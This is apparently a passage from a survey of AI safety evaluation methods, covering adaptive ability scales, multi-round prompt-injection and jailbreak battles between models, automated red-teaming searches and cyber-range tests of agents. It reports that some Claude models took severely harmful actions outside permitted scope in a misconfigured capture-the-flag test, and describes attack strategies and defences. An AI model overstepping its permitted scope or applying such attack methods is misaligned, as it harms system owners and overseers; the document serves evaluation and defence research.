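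To build the scales, Wang and colleagues generated 500 random combinations for each behaviour and ran them on the nine models. They planned 40 trials per model and item, but stopped after 14 if every model had passed or failed every time. They kept an item if at least one of the nine passed it between 20% and 80% of the time. This left 183 to 416 anchor items per behaviour, whose difficulties then stayed fixed.

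A new model is first tested on five anchor items of varied difficulty. The method then repeatedly picks the most informative anchor item, runs it 40 times and updates its estimate of the model's ability. It stops once the estimate has moved by less than 0.02 logits three times in a row, or after 50 steps. If the estimate is more than half a logit outside the range of the nine calibration models for two steps in a row, the method starts searching for new items.

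The search looks for items that the new model passes about half the time. In each round it picks a request, a number of modifications and a compatible set of them, and a language model usually writes the combined prompt. It then measures the pass rate *p* and calculates a reward:

reward = 1 − 2|*p* − 0.5|

The reward is 1 when the model passes half the time, 0.5 when it passes a quarter or three quarters of the time, and 0 when it always passes or always fails. Requests and modifications that received high rewards become more likely in later rounds. The search shifts towards more modifications if an item is too easy and towards fewer if it is too hard. An attacker would instead make the reward highest when the model always fails. The search aims to find 50 items and stops after 1,000 rounds, or after 200 rounds without a new one.

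At this point only one model has answered the new items, and its ability is still uncertain. A 50% pass rate could come from a strong model on hard items or a weak model on easy ones. Wang and colleagues therefore run the new items on the nine calibration models, again with 40 trials each. Those models' abilities are already known, so their pass rates determine the difficulty of each new item. The program then re-estimates the new model's ability from both old and new items.

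This extension works only over a limited range. In the test on harmful requests, one new model was at 3.28 and the best calibration model was at 1.05. By the Rasch formula, the best calibration model would pass an item of difficulty 3.28 about 4 times in 40, and an average calibration model would pass it once or twice. A few passes per model are enough for a rough estimate of the item's difficulty. But if an item were six logits above the best calibration model, all nine models together would probably not pass it once in 360 trials, and testers would need stronger calibration models.

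### How well the scale held up

Wang and colleagues first checked whether the item difficulties depend on which models they used for calibration. They removed each of the nine models in turn and recalculated the difficulties. The order of the items barely changed, with a rank correlation of at least 0.978, where 1 means identical order. The removed model's estimated ability changed by at most 0.082 logits on the recalculated scale.

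This is a lenient test, because each recalculation reuses eight of the nine models. Wang and colleagues say that it does not show what would happen with a different panel. An item's difficulty typically shifted by only about 0.1 logits, but in every category at least one item moved by more than 10. In simulated data that followed the Rasch model exactly, the typical shift was about a third as large, which suggests that real responses do not quite fit the Rasch model.

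A second check tested the search itself, using the nine calibration models as targets. Stronger models got harder items, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.97 between a model's ability and the average difficulty of its items. Predictions for single items were much rougher. The predicted pass rate typically differed from the observed one by 14 to 34 points, depending on the model and behaviour. With 40 trials, chance alone would put the observed rate about 8 points from the true one.

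Wang and colleagues tried to place five new models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, none from a family in the calibration panel. For each model, they compared the estimate from the short adaptive test with one from all the anchor items. For models within the panel's range, the two estimates differed by an average of 0.13 to 0.24 logits, depending on the behaviour.

Seven of the 20 placements fell outside the range. Before any extension, the average gap for these was 0.74 logits on harmful requests, 0.71 on sycophancy and 0.38 on over-refusal, but only 0.09 on constrained instructions, where the one model outside the range was close to its edge. Wang and colleagues then extended the scale for six of the seven:

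| Model and behaviour | Short test, before | All anchors, before | Short test plus new items | All anchors plus new items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-H1R-7B, harmful requests | 4.91 | 3.60 | 3.12 | 3.28 |
| phi-4, harmful requests | 2.76 | 2.19 | 2.80 | 2.26 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, harmful requests | 2.11 | 1.78 | 2.01 | 1.79 |
| Falcon-H1R-7B, over-refusal | −1.81 | −2.20 | −2.34 | −2.22 |
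| Falcon-H1R-7B, constrained instructions | 1.28 | 1.38 | 1.99 | 1.76 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, sycophancy | 1.78 | 3.13 | 2.35 | 2.96 |

The extension roughly halved the average gap, from about 0.7 logits to 0.3. Some of that improvement is automatic, because both estimates now share about 50 new items and would agree better even if those items had the wrong difficulties. The remaining gaps, of 0.12 to 0.61 logits, are much larger than the stated standard errors of 0.02 to 0.05, which were calculated as if the difficulties were exact and the Rasch model were true. Repeating an item 40 times reduces the noise on that item, but averaging out a model's particular strengths and weaknesses requires more items.

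The last row of the table shows a more practical problem. On sycophancy, the calibration models ranged from −2.44 to 2.18. The short test placed Phi-4-reasoning-plus within that range, at 1.78, but all the anchors together put it at 3.13. Judging by the short test's final estimate, that test alone would not have triggered an extension. Wang and colleagues knew the model was out of range because they had also run every anchor item, which an ordinary user of the method would be trying to avoid. An error of 1.35 logits is large, equivalent to the difference between passing an item 50% of the time and passing it 79% of the time.

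### What the scale takes for granted

All these estimates assume that one number can describe a model's ability at a given behaviour. One number clearly can't describe its ability across different behaviours. Falcon-H1R-7B was the best of the five new models at refusing harmful requests and the worst at answering harmless ones. The same was true of Qwen3-30B-A3B among the nine calibration models. Both models probably refuse many requests of every kind, and a single "safety" scale would hide that. Wang and colleagues avoid this by keeping the four scales separate. Hofmann and colleagues got worse results with one scale for all six benchmarks than with six scales.

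It is less clear whether one number is enough within a single behaviour. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) suggests that one number may be enough for language models, because they all learn mainly by predicting internet text, and tests this on five MMLU subjects. The argument is weaker for refusals, which depend more on later training that differs between developers. In MLCommons' jailbreak tests, role-play succeeded far more often than encoded text, and a model could easily resist one much better than the other.

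Wang and colleagues compared the Rasch model with more complex models, including some with two or three dimensions of ability. The multidimensional models fitted the data better but were much worse at predicting held-out responses. Rasch predicted best for three of the four behaviours, and a model with discrimination and guessing parameters predicted best for harmful requests. This supports using Rasch with nine calibration models, but it does not show that ability has only one dimension, because nine models are too few to estimate more dimensions.

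The theory also requires that two models of equal ability have the same chance of answering each item correctly, so the order of difficulty must be the same for all models. Translating the items could change that order. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) examined this in models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, using two sets of questions translated from English. Four of the seven languages in one set are European, which may make the difficulties look more consistent across languages than they usually are. A tester who calibrates items in English should check the difficulties again before using a translation. Other stressors may also reorder the items.

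Another assumption is that, for a model of given ability, passing one item does not make passing another more likely. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that a model can violate this even if it has no memory of earlier items. If one role-play jailbreak works on a model, others built on the same trick probably will too. Ten such items therefore give less information than ten unrelated ones, but the standard error formula gives them the same weight.

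Calibration models can overlap in the same way. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends checking for dependence among related models. Of the nine models in Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, three are from the Qwen family and three are Gemma 3 models, so the panel is less varied than its size suggests.

The panel's nine models are also well behind the frontier. All are open-weight, and the largest has 72 billion parameters. No one has shown that items which separate these models also separate the strongest ones. Li and colleagues found that ability estimates were less accurate for models newer than those used for calibration. On ARC, a set of school science questions, they calibrated on models released before May 2024 and tested on later ones. The average error in ability rose from 0.084 to 0.126 logits at the strictest threshold. The estimates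 are still usable, but the later models came from the same public leaderboard, and a new frontier system would differ more from the calibration models.

### Why the half-pass point misses rare failures

An ability estimate shows the difficulty at which a model starts to fail often. This is useful for tracking progress, but it gives little information about how often the model fails on items well within its ability, and those failures can matter most for safety.

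Two models can reach the half-pass point at about the same difficulty but fail easy items at very different rates. If the first follows the Rasch curve exactly, it fails about once in 1,100 attempts on items seven logits below its ability. The second is identical except that it always fails on 1% of items, whatever their difficulty. This lowers its half-pass point by only 0.02 logits, far too little for a test with a standard error of 0.1 to detect, but it makes the model fail about twelve times as often on items seven logits below its ability.

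The two models differ on easy items, and a tester who ran about 300 of them would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one breakdown. An adaptive test skips those items to save effort, because a response to an item five logits below the model's ability gives about one thirty-eighth as much information as a response to an item at its level.

The rules for choosing items also exclude easy ones. ATLAS discards items that more than 95% of the calibration models pass. Dynamic Boundary Evaluation discards any item that all nine models pass more than 80% of the time, so a harmful request that each model handles safely in 39 out of 40 trials would never become an anchor. That item is nearly worthless for measuring ability, but it matters for safety because someone who sends the request 40 times can expect to get a harmful answer.

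Pass-or-fail scoring also gives every failure the same weight. A reply with one mildly improper detail and a reply with working instructions for a weapon each count as one failure, so the ability estimate cannot distinguish them. A tester who cares about the second kind has to search for it directly, rewarding the search both for finding a failure and for how much harm that failure could do.

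## Adversaries that learn from the model's answers

An attacker can use any failure that serves their purpose, whether the task is near the limit of the model's ability or well within it. Each reply from the model helps the attacker choose what to try next. Researchers who studied attacks on image classifiers worked out how to test against this kind of attacker a few years before chatbots became common.

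### A rule from image classifiers

An adversarial example is an input altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. In the late 2010s, researchers kept publishing defences that held up against existing attacks and then failed against new ones. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single machine-learning conference. Its attacks defeated six completely and one partially, within the limits that each defence's designers had set for the attacker.

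They concluded that designers must test a defence with an adaptive attack, meaning one built after the defence is final and with full knowledge of it. If the designers then patch the defence, the attacker gets to adapt again. The designer has the harder task because they have to show that no attack works, and a single successful one disproves that.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) turned the rule into a checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. The checklist begins with a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do, because nobody can disprove a claim of robustness that leaves these unspecified. They also explain why random trials are a poor substitute for an adversary. If a system fails on one random input in a billion, a million random trials have only about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

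By 2020, designers tested nearly all new defences with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still defeated all 13 defences they selected. The designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adjusting it to the new one. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found the same pattern in language models, where most of 12 defences that had looked strong failed under adaptive testing.

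### What an adaptive test has to specify

Tramèr and colleagues insisted that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each has to suit a particular defence. Language models have since automated part of the work. One model writes an attack and keeps revising it in response to the target's replies. This is adaptive in a narrower sense than Athalye and colleagues meant, because the attacking model adjusts to the replies but may have no information about how the target's defences work.

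Such a test has more parts than a list of questions, and a tester has to specify each one before anyone else can repeat the test. The clearest example is the benchmark in *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), which calls each series of attempts a battle.

| Part of the test | What the tester decides | Main setting used by Jain and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | The target's task, and the part of its input that the attacker writes | 21 tasks, such as reviewing code or sorting support tickets |
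| Attacker | Which model attacks, and under what instructions | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Memory | What each side keeps from earlier rounds | The attacker sees its past attempts, the replies and the judge's feedback; the target starts afresh each time |
| Rounds | How many attempts a battle allows | Up to 15 |
| Success check | What counts as a failure by the target | A program looks for a forbidden item or decision in the output |
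| Stopping rule | When a battle ends | At the first success, or after round 15 |

The same three models served as targets. The main experiment had 945 battles, five for each combination of 21 scenarios and nine pairings of attacker and target. In one scenario, the target is a coding assistant whose input includes a previous user's password. In another, it decides whether a conference should accept a paper, and the attacker writes the authors' response to the reviews. All the secrets are invented, and the targets only produce text, so nothing they approve takes effect.

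The resulting rates describe these scenarios, not attacks in general. During development, Jain and colleagues revised scenarios, aiming for attackers to win 30% to 70% of battles between evenly matched models. They calibrated the scenarios with older GPT models, which may have affected which weaknesses they expose.

### One round against fifteen

Each target faced 315 battles. The table shows how many of them the attackers had won by a given round:

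| Round | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | All 945 battles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 (0.3%) |
| 3 | 12 | 7 | 16 | 35 (3.7%) |
| 5 | 13 | 12 | 23 | 48 (5.1%) |
| 10 | 23 | 21 | 41 | 85 (9.0%) |
| 15 | 25 (7.9%) | 30 (9.5%) | 53 (16.8%) | 108 (11.4%) |

A test that stopped after one round would have measured an attack success rate of 1% or less for every target. But the increase does not prove that the attackers learned anything, because fifteen attempts are more likely than one to produce a success by chance. If every attempt had an independent 0.3% chance, at least one of fifteen would succeed about 4.7% of the time. The first-round rate is based on only three successes, so the true chance could be high enough to explain the whole increase.

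Jain and colleagues used a control to test whether attackers learn from the target's replies. On three scenarios, they gave every attacker 15 attempts per battle but let only some see their earlier attempts and the replies. Attackers with this history won 13 of 36 battles, and attackers without it won none. The difference is large even for a small sample, although 11 of the 13 wins came from one attacker, Opus 4.6.

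Attacks by Opus 4.6 succeeded in 31 of 54 battles when the target could not remember earlier rounds, and in 17 when it could. Nearly all of the drop came from one scenario, in which the target turns meeting notes into a list of tasks. Wins there fell from 13 of 18 to 1, compared with a fall from 18 of 36 to 16 in the other two scenarios combined. Memory may therefore protect some tasks much more than others. It also lasts only for one session, so an attacker who can open a new session can avoid it.

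In both of those conditions, the attacker's instructions described a target with no memory. Jain and colleagues also wrote instructions for attacking a target with memory. With these, the attacker won 8 of 54 battles against targets with memory, fewer than with the original instructions. Against targets without memory, it won 2 of 54, compared with 31 under the original instructions. Changing the attacker's instructions thus made a bigger difference than changing the target's memory.

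### Replaying the winning attacks

An adaptive test leaves behind a collection of attacks that worked, and it would be cheap to reuse them as an ordinary fixed benchmark. To see how well this would work, Jain and colleagues took the attacker's messages from 62 winning battles and sent each sequence three times to each of the three models. The table shows how often the replays succeeded:

| Model the attack originally beat | Replayed on Opus 4.6 | Replayed on GPT-5.4 | Replayed on Gemini 2.5 Pro |
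|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 44% | 14% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 69% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 5% | 74% |

Overall, 67% of replays succeeded on the original model and 12% on the others. A third of replays on the original model failed, probably because a model's replies vary and some of the original wins were lucky. More than half of the successes on other models came from attacks found on GPT-5.4 and replayed on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without that pairing, the success rate on other models falls to 5%.

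A tester who collects attacks against one model and runs them on its rivals would therefore tend to overestimate the rivals' safety. The collection is more useful for checking whether a developer has fixed a known weakness, as long as the tester runs each attack several times.

### Two scenarios with opposite rankings

Judged by the totals, Opus 4.6 was the hardest target and Gemini 2.5 Pro the easiest, while the gap between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 was well within chance. Two of the scenarios look nothing like the totals. Jain and colleagues ran each of them again twice, the second time with Opus 4.6 as the only attacker:

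| Scenario and run | Wins against Opus 4.6 | Wins against GPT-5.4 | Wins against Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting a password, main experiment | 9 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| Protecting a password, first repeat | 30 of 60 | 6 of 60 | 3 of 60 |
| Protecting a password, second repeat | 38 of 60 | 14 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Judging a paper, main experiment | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
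| Judging a paper, first repeat | 0 of 60 | 1 of 60 | 26 of 60 |
| Judging a paper, second repeat | 0 of 60 | 1 of 60 | 47 of 60 |

They picked these scenarios because the gaps in the main experiment were large. Gaps chosen for their size usually shrink when measured again, but these held up in new battles. A company that wants a coding assistant to keep secrets would choose badly if it relied on the overall rate.

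The two weaknesses also need different remedies. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph to the target's instructions, telling it to trust the main text over later additions that contradict it. Across six scenarios, the attacker's wins fell from 110 to 70 out of 270. In the paper-judging scenario they fell from 13 of 45 to none, but in the password scenario they stayed at 18 of 45. The protocol gives the attacker its goal and feedback from earlier rounds, so the attacker apparently had to infer the new paragraph from the target's replies. Athalye and colleagues require testing against an attacker who knows the defense, and such an attacker might still get through.

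Even the models' overall ranking depends on how success is checked. The main check ignored some secrets that appeared inside refusals. A broader check that scanned the whole output counted 152 wins instead of 108. It put Opus 4.6 at 15.2% and GPT-5.4 at 10.8%, reversing their order. Neither check is clearly right, because a refusal that quotes a password does leak it, but in some of the extra wins the target only repeated text the attacker had supplied.

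The defences built around a model can affect its security more than the choice of model does. In an open competition, 20 teams built defences around the same small model, gpt-oss-20b, and 21 teams built attackers. Over about 17,600 scored battles, the attackers' success rate against each team's defence ranged from 5.7% to 32.2%, a wider range than among the three frontier models. Teams' success on harmless tasks had almost no correlation with their security, so the safer defences were not simply refusing more. However, the harmless tasks used different scenarios and possibly different versions of the defences.

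### Single prompts and conversations

Jain and colleagues mostly let the attacker start a new session for every attempt. Attackers can also work within one conversation, where earlier messages remain in the target's context. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) of the networking company Cisco compared such attacks with single prompts. They tested 15 closed models with 2,006 single prompts each and, across all the models, 6,986 attacks in which the attacker could adapt over several turns.

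Success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% on single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% in conversation. Eight models differed by more than 15 percentage points between the two tests, and not all in the same direction:

| Model | Success with single prompts | Success in conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
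| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |

Gemini 3 Pro looks about twice as safe as Nova 2 Lite on single prompts, but attacks on it succeeded nine times as often in conversation. Differences this large are unlikely to be noise, so a buyer cannot infer how a model will behave in conversation from its single-prompt score. The two Grok rows show the same model with one setting changed, which roughly halved the attack success rate in conversation.

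It is harder to say why the three Nova models did better in conversation. Conley and Chang ran both tests on each model, but the tests were not paired, because the conversations did not use the same material as the prompts. Cisco's team had compiled the prompts partly by picking ones that tended to work. Any one model's gap between the two tests therefore reflects both the extra turns and the change of content.

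The numbers are also less precise than they would be with 6,986 independent attacks, because the attacks came from 1,456 conversations, fewer than 100 per model, and attacks within a conversation probably succeed or fail together. Conversations contained nearly five attacks on average, so the share with at least one success could be well above the reported rate.

Conley and Chang recommend that developers publish both rates for each release, broken down by type of attack, and that a gap of more than 15 points prompt a manual review. Their results support publishing both rates. The 15-point threshold is more arbitrary, and it would not flag Claude Opus 4.5, even though that model's rate was five times as high in conversation.

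### Benchmark questions as starting points

A test can adapt its subject as well as its wording. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) presents a Microsoft system that uses existing benchmark items as seeds in a search for failures. One model, the challenger, writes a test, often by adapting a seed. The target responds, and a judge decides whether it failed and how severely. The challenger receives a summary of earlier results and must vary features such as the subject, language or format so that the search does not keep producing copies of one successful test.

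After a first pass through all the risk categories, the program usually chooses the next one by Thompson sampling, a standard way of dividing effort between promising options and untested ones. For each category, it counts the tests *n* and the failures *f*, draws a random number from the distribution Beta(*f* + 1, *n* − *f* + 1), and picks the category with the highest draw. For an untested category, the draw is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. After 40 tests, it will be close to 0.5 if there were 20 failures and usually below 0.1 if there were none. The program therefore tests categories with high failure rates more often, but still sometimes tests the others.

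These draws are based on the number of failures, not their severity. Severity has only an indirect influence, because the challenger's summary includes some of the highest-risk earlier tests. A category with many trivial failures can therefore receive more tests than one with a few serious ones.

Zhang and colleagues compared the search with simply replaying the stored benchmark prompts. On three collections, with 4,090 seed cases in all, the search produced a higher failure rate for every target that had a replay result to compare. They then fixed the target, Kimi K2.6, and tried seven models as challenger and as judge in every combination:

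| Challenger | Average failure rate over seven judges | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.8% | 27.7% to 77.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.8% | 12.3% to 38.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23.3% | 16.7% to 34.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 21.1% | 15.0% to 28.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 9.7% to 27.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 13.3% | 9.3% to 21.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.7% | 8.1% to 22.0% |
| None (stored prompts replayed) | 2.9% | 0% to 5.5% |

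Even the least productive pairing of challenger and judge found failures at a higher rate than replay did under any judge. The choice of challenger accounted for 73.9% of the variation between the 49 pairings, and the choice of judge, taken alone, for 5.6%. The second figure understates the judge's importance. With GPT-5.5 as challenger, the failure rate was 27.7% under one judge and 77.0% under another. The judge's verdicts also guide the search, so a different judge leads to different tests.

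To check the judging, Zhang and colleagues had six other models review 282 verdicts, and the models agreed with 98.9% of them. Those verdicts all came from a run in which Kimi K2.6 played every role, so the review doesn't show whether judges would agree on the tests that GPT-5.5 wrote, where the results diverged most.

Zhang and colleagues stress that none of these percentages estimates how often the target fails in use. Suppose a model fails 2% of tests in eleven categories and 50% in a twelfth. Testing all the categories equally would give a failure rate of 6%. A search that put two thirds of its tests into the twelfth category would give 34% for the same model. In one run of 99 rounds, CART put two thirds of its later tests into the two weakest categories.

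CART also differs from replay in more than one way. It tests for faults such as overconfidence, invented facts and needless refusals, while many of the stored prompts ask for something harmful. On the collection made from established jailbreak and harm benchmarks, CART had some of its highest failure rates on these faults and one of its lowest on jailbreaks. The comparison also lacked a control like the one used by Jain and colleagues, in which the attacker keeps trying but cannot see what happened on earlier attempts. CART finds failures that replay misses, but a strong model might have found some of them by rewriting the seeds without any feedback.

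### How the attacker limits the result

An adaptive test can find only what its attacker is able and willing to produce. In the main experiment by Jain and colleagues, each model fought 315 battles as attacker. Opus 4.6 won 53, Gemini 2.5 Pro won 38 and GPT-5.4 won 17. Against the same three targets, a tester using only GPT-5.4 would have reported an overall success rate of 5.4%, while one using only Opus 4.6 would have reported 16.8%.

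One remedy is to use several attackers, since they may succeed in different scenarios. Jain and colleagues report that all three together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone, but this is a weaker reason to use several, because the three together fought three times as many battles. Every winning input in the experiment was distinct, so given the same number of battles, the best attacker might have found about three times as many.

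*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) covered more than 600 pairings of attacker and target, and found that stronger models were better attackers and that success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. If a tester keeps the same attacker for several years, success rates may therefore fall only because newer targets are more capable than it is. But more capable targets are not always harder to attack. In Cisco's conversations, attacks succeeded about twice as often against GPT-5.4 as against its smaller versions, Mini and Nano.

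An attacking model may also refuse to attack, because developers train models to turn down harmful requests and a request to write an attack can look harmful. Jain and colleagues name this as a limit of their benchmark and recommend using human testers as well, who have no such training. People can also attack in large numbers. In a public competition that NIST, the US standards agency, helped to analyse, more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts against 13 frontier models.

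The number of rounds also limits the measured success rate. Carlini and colleagues advise testers to verify that doubling the number of attack steps no longer raises success. The benchmark by Jain and colleagues doesn't meet that standard, since wins rose from 48 to 85 between rounds 5 and 10, and a fifth of all wins came in the last five rounds. They attribute the 15-round limit to their computing budget. Their success rates are therefore lower bounds on what the same attackers could achieve with more rounds, and a scenario without a win may still be breakable.

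Other tests show how much the right limit varies. In *AgentLAB* (2026), the success rate of one type of attack on GPT-4o rose to about 80% within five turns. VentureBeat reported a slower rise in Anthropic's own tests of Claude Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface without safeguards, from 17.8% after one attempt to 78.6% by the 200th. When AI4I (2026), an Italian research institute, tested two frontier models, most successful attacks needed only one or two revisions, and further rounds added little. A tester cannot know in advance which pattern a target will follow, so the safest course is to report the success rate at every round, as Jain and colleagues did, and to continue until it levels off or the budget runs out.

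## Interactive environments as tests

In the attacks described so far, the target mostly replied in text, and its replies changed nothing outside the conversation. An AI agent's harness also lets the model run commands, edit files or send messages, and the model chooses its next action based on the results. To test an agent, evaluators need an environment where its actions have consequences, such as a simulated office, computer network or game.

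### How an environment differs from a question set

An environment has a state, such as the files on a disk or the balance of an account. The agent sees part of the state and takes an action. A program then computes the new state and returns another partial view. The cycle repeats until the agent stops or uses up the test budget. A judge then inspects the final state, the agent's answer or the log of its actions.

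In an interactive environment, unlike a fixed set of questions, an agent's actions change the problems it faces later. An agent that deletes a file at step 11 must manage without it at step 12, so two agents with the same task soon face different problems. Testers can also apply stress while the agent is working by lengthening the task, making a tool fail, changing a fact the agent has already looked up, or adding an opponent.

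The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, began with capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver searches for hidden text on a target machine. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained that these challenges were too simple and unrealistic for advanced systems and represented defensive monitoring poorly. AISI therefore started building cyber ranges, which are simulated networks whose computers and weaknesses form a chain that starts from first access to the network.

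When a task has many steps, even a small error rate can make most runs fail. One AISI range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps. An agent that completed each step 96% of the time and could never recover from a mistake would finish 27% of its runs. Halving its error rate to 2% would raise that to 52%. Real agents do recover from some mistakes, but the share of runs that pass can still jump after a small improvement, so testers should also record how far each run got.

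When a test is a chain of steps, getting stuck on one can also prevent testers from measuring the skills needed later. Claude Mythos Preview at first failed Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial control system, because it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network. AISI warned that this failure did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. Testers have to start some runs beyond the obstacle to measure skill at the later stages.

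### Injecting faults

To inject faults, a tester puts a small program between the agent and its tools. The program passes most calls through unchanged but answers some with a time-out, an error message or an out-of-date record. As in other paired tests, the tester runs each task with and without the faults.

Giving every agent the same amount of stress is difficult. If 2% of calls fail at random, an agent that makes 10 calls has an 18% chance of meeting at least one fault, while an agent that makes 100 calls has an 87% chance. An agent that double-checks its work makes more calls, so it faces a harsher test. The tester can instead trigger the fault at a specific event, such as the first attempt to make a payment. Every agent that gets that far then meets the same fault, but developers can more easily train for it.

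An error message alerts the agent to a problem, but an out-of-date record looks normal, so the agent will catch it only by checking another source. Trying to recover from an error can also do damage. If a payment goes through but the confirmation times out, an agent that tries again pays twice. A judge that checked only whether the money arrived would pass that agent, so the judge needs to compare the whole final state with the intended one.

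Some faults leave no legitimate way to finish a task, and the agent should then stop and report the problem. In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic described several tests of this kind, which it built after its models had attacked real systems during security exercises. One test replicated a misconfigured capture-the-flag task whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. In that test, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic says that uncertainty about the setup makes it hard to know how worrying the 30% is. A judge that counted only captured flags would have rewarded the behaviour these tests are meant to detect.

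### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An agent can take a different route each time it attempts a task, so one run shows little about its reliability. If each run succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all of *k* runs succeed is *p*^*k*, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For three runs:

| Success rate per run | All three succeed | At least one succeeds |
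|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| 70% | 34.3% | 97.3% |
| 90% | 72.9% | 99.9% |

An agent with a 70% success rate is too unreliable for a company that needs it to issue refunds correctly every time, but it is nearly certain to succeed for an attacker who needs only one success and can retry without anyone noticing.

These figures assume that every task is equally hard for the agent. If it instead always succeeded at 70% of the tasks and always failed at the rest, both columns would show 70%. If repeated runs of the same task are independent, uneven difficulty can only raise the first figure above 34% and lower the second below 97%. To keep runs independent, the tester has to reset the environment completely each time, because files left over from one run can help or hinder the next.

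The share of questions a model answers correctly on every attempt doesn't show whether its errors are scattered or fall on the same questions each time. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) gives OpenAI's figure for GPT-6.2 Astra on a test of finding facts in spreadsheets and reports, where the model answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. If all the questions were equally hard, its accuracy on a single attempt would be about 91%. If it always got the same questions wrong and the rest right, its accuracy would be 62.5%. A user could fix many of the scattered errors by running the model several times and taking the most common answer, but this wouldn't help with questions it always gets wrong.

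Small numbers of runs also make progress hard to judge. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, an early version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer one in 6 of 10. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear by chance more than a third of the time. The newer version's 3 successes in 10 on Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, are better evidence of improvement. Even a 30% success rate per try gives an attacker with ten tries a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

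### The Zero Energy network

In December 2026, AISI reported on its hardest range so far, the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes stronger security than in The Last Ones and no planted way in. The agent started on an attacking machine without login credentials and had to recover the scrambled form of an administrator's password, which would give it control of the research systems.

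Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure problem cut another short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence of a high success rate, but not of 100%, since a model that succeeds 78% of the time has a 5% chance of such a streak.

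The conditions of the test determine what this result means. The main ones come from Mathur and from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026):

| Condition | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Automated protection on each machine, but no person or AI responding to alarms | Made the attack easier |
| A setup error gave access to protected internal services | Let the models skip breaking in from outside |
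| A Windows protection for stored credentials was off | Made the attack easier |
| The systems lacked patches from September 2026 onwards | Made the attack easier |
| OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off | Showed what the models can do, not what the public can get from them |
| No internet access | Probably made the attack harder |
| No human guidance | Probably made the attack harder |

AISI had meant the models to break into the outward-facing machines first, but an error in the router's configuration let them make connections that appeared to come from inside the network and reach the internal services directly. Security testers call this starting position "assumed compromise", and it is legitimate to test because real attackers often get in with a stolen password. But the result does not show whether the models could have got in without the error. AISI plans to test starting positions both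 inside and outside the network in the next version.

The lack of defenders may matter even more, because the attacks were slow. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours, which would give a security team plenty of time to notice. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautioned that the test doesn't prove that a model could evade a capable team, or that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

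Both Astra models devised new techniques as they went, without help, which clearly shows an important capability. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, its failures suggest that the setup error alone did not make the range easy.

### Two harnesses for the same games

The harness can change an agent's score as much as the environment does. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. The score depends on both whether the player finishes and how few actions it takes.

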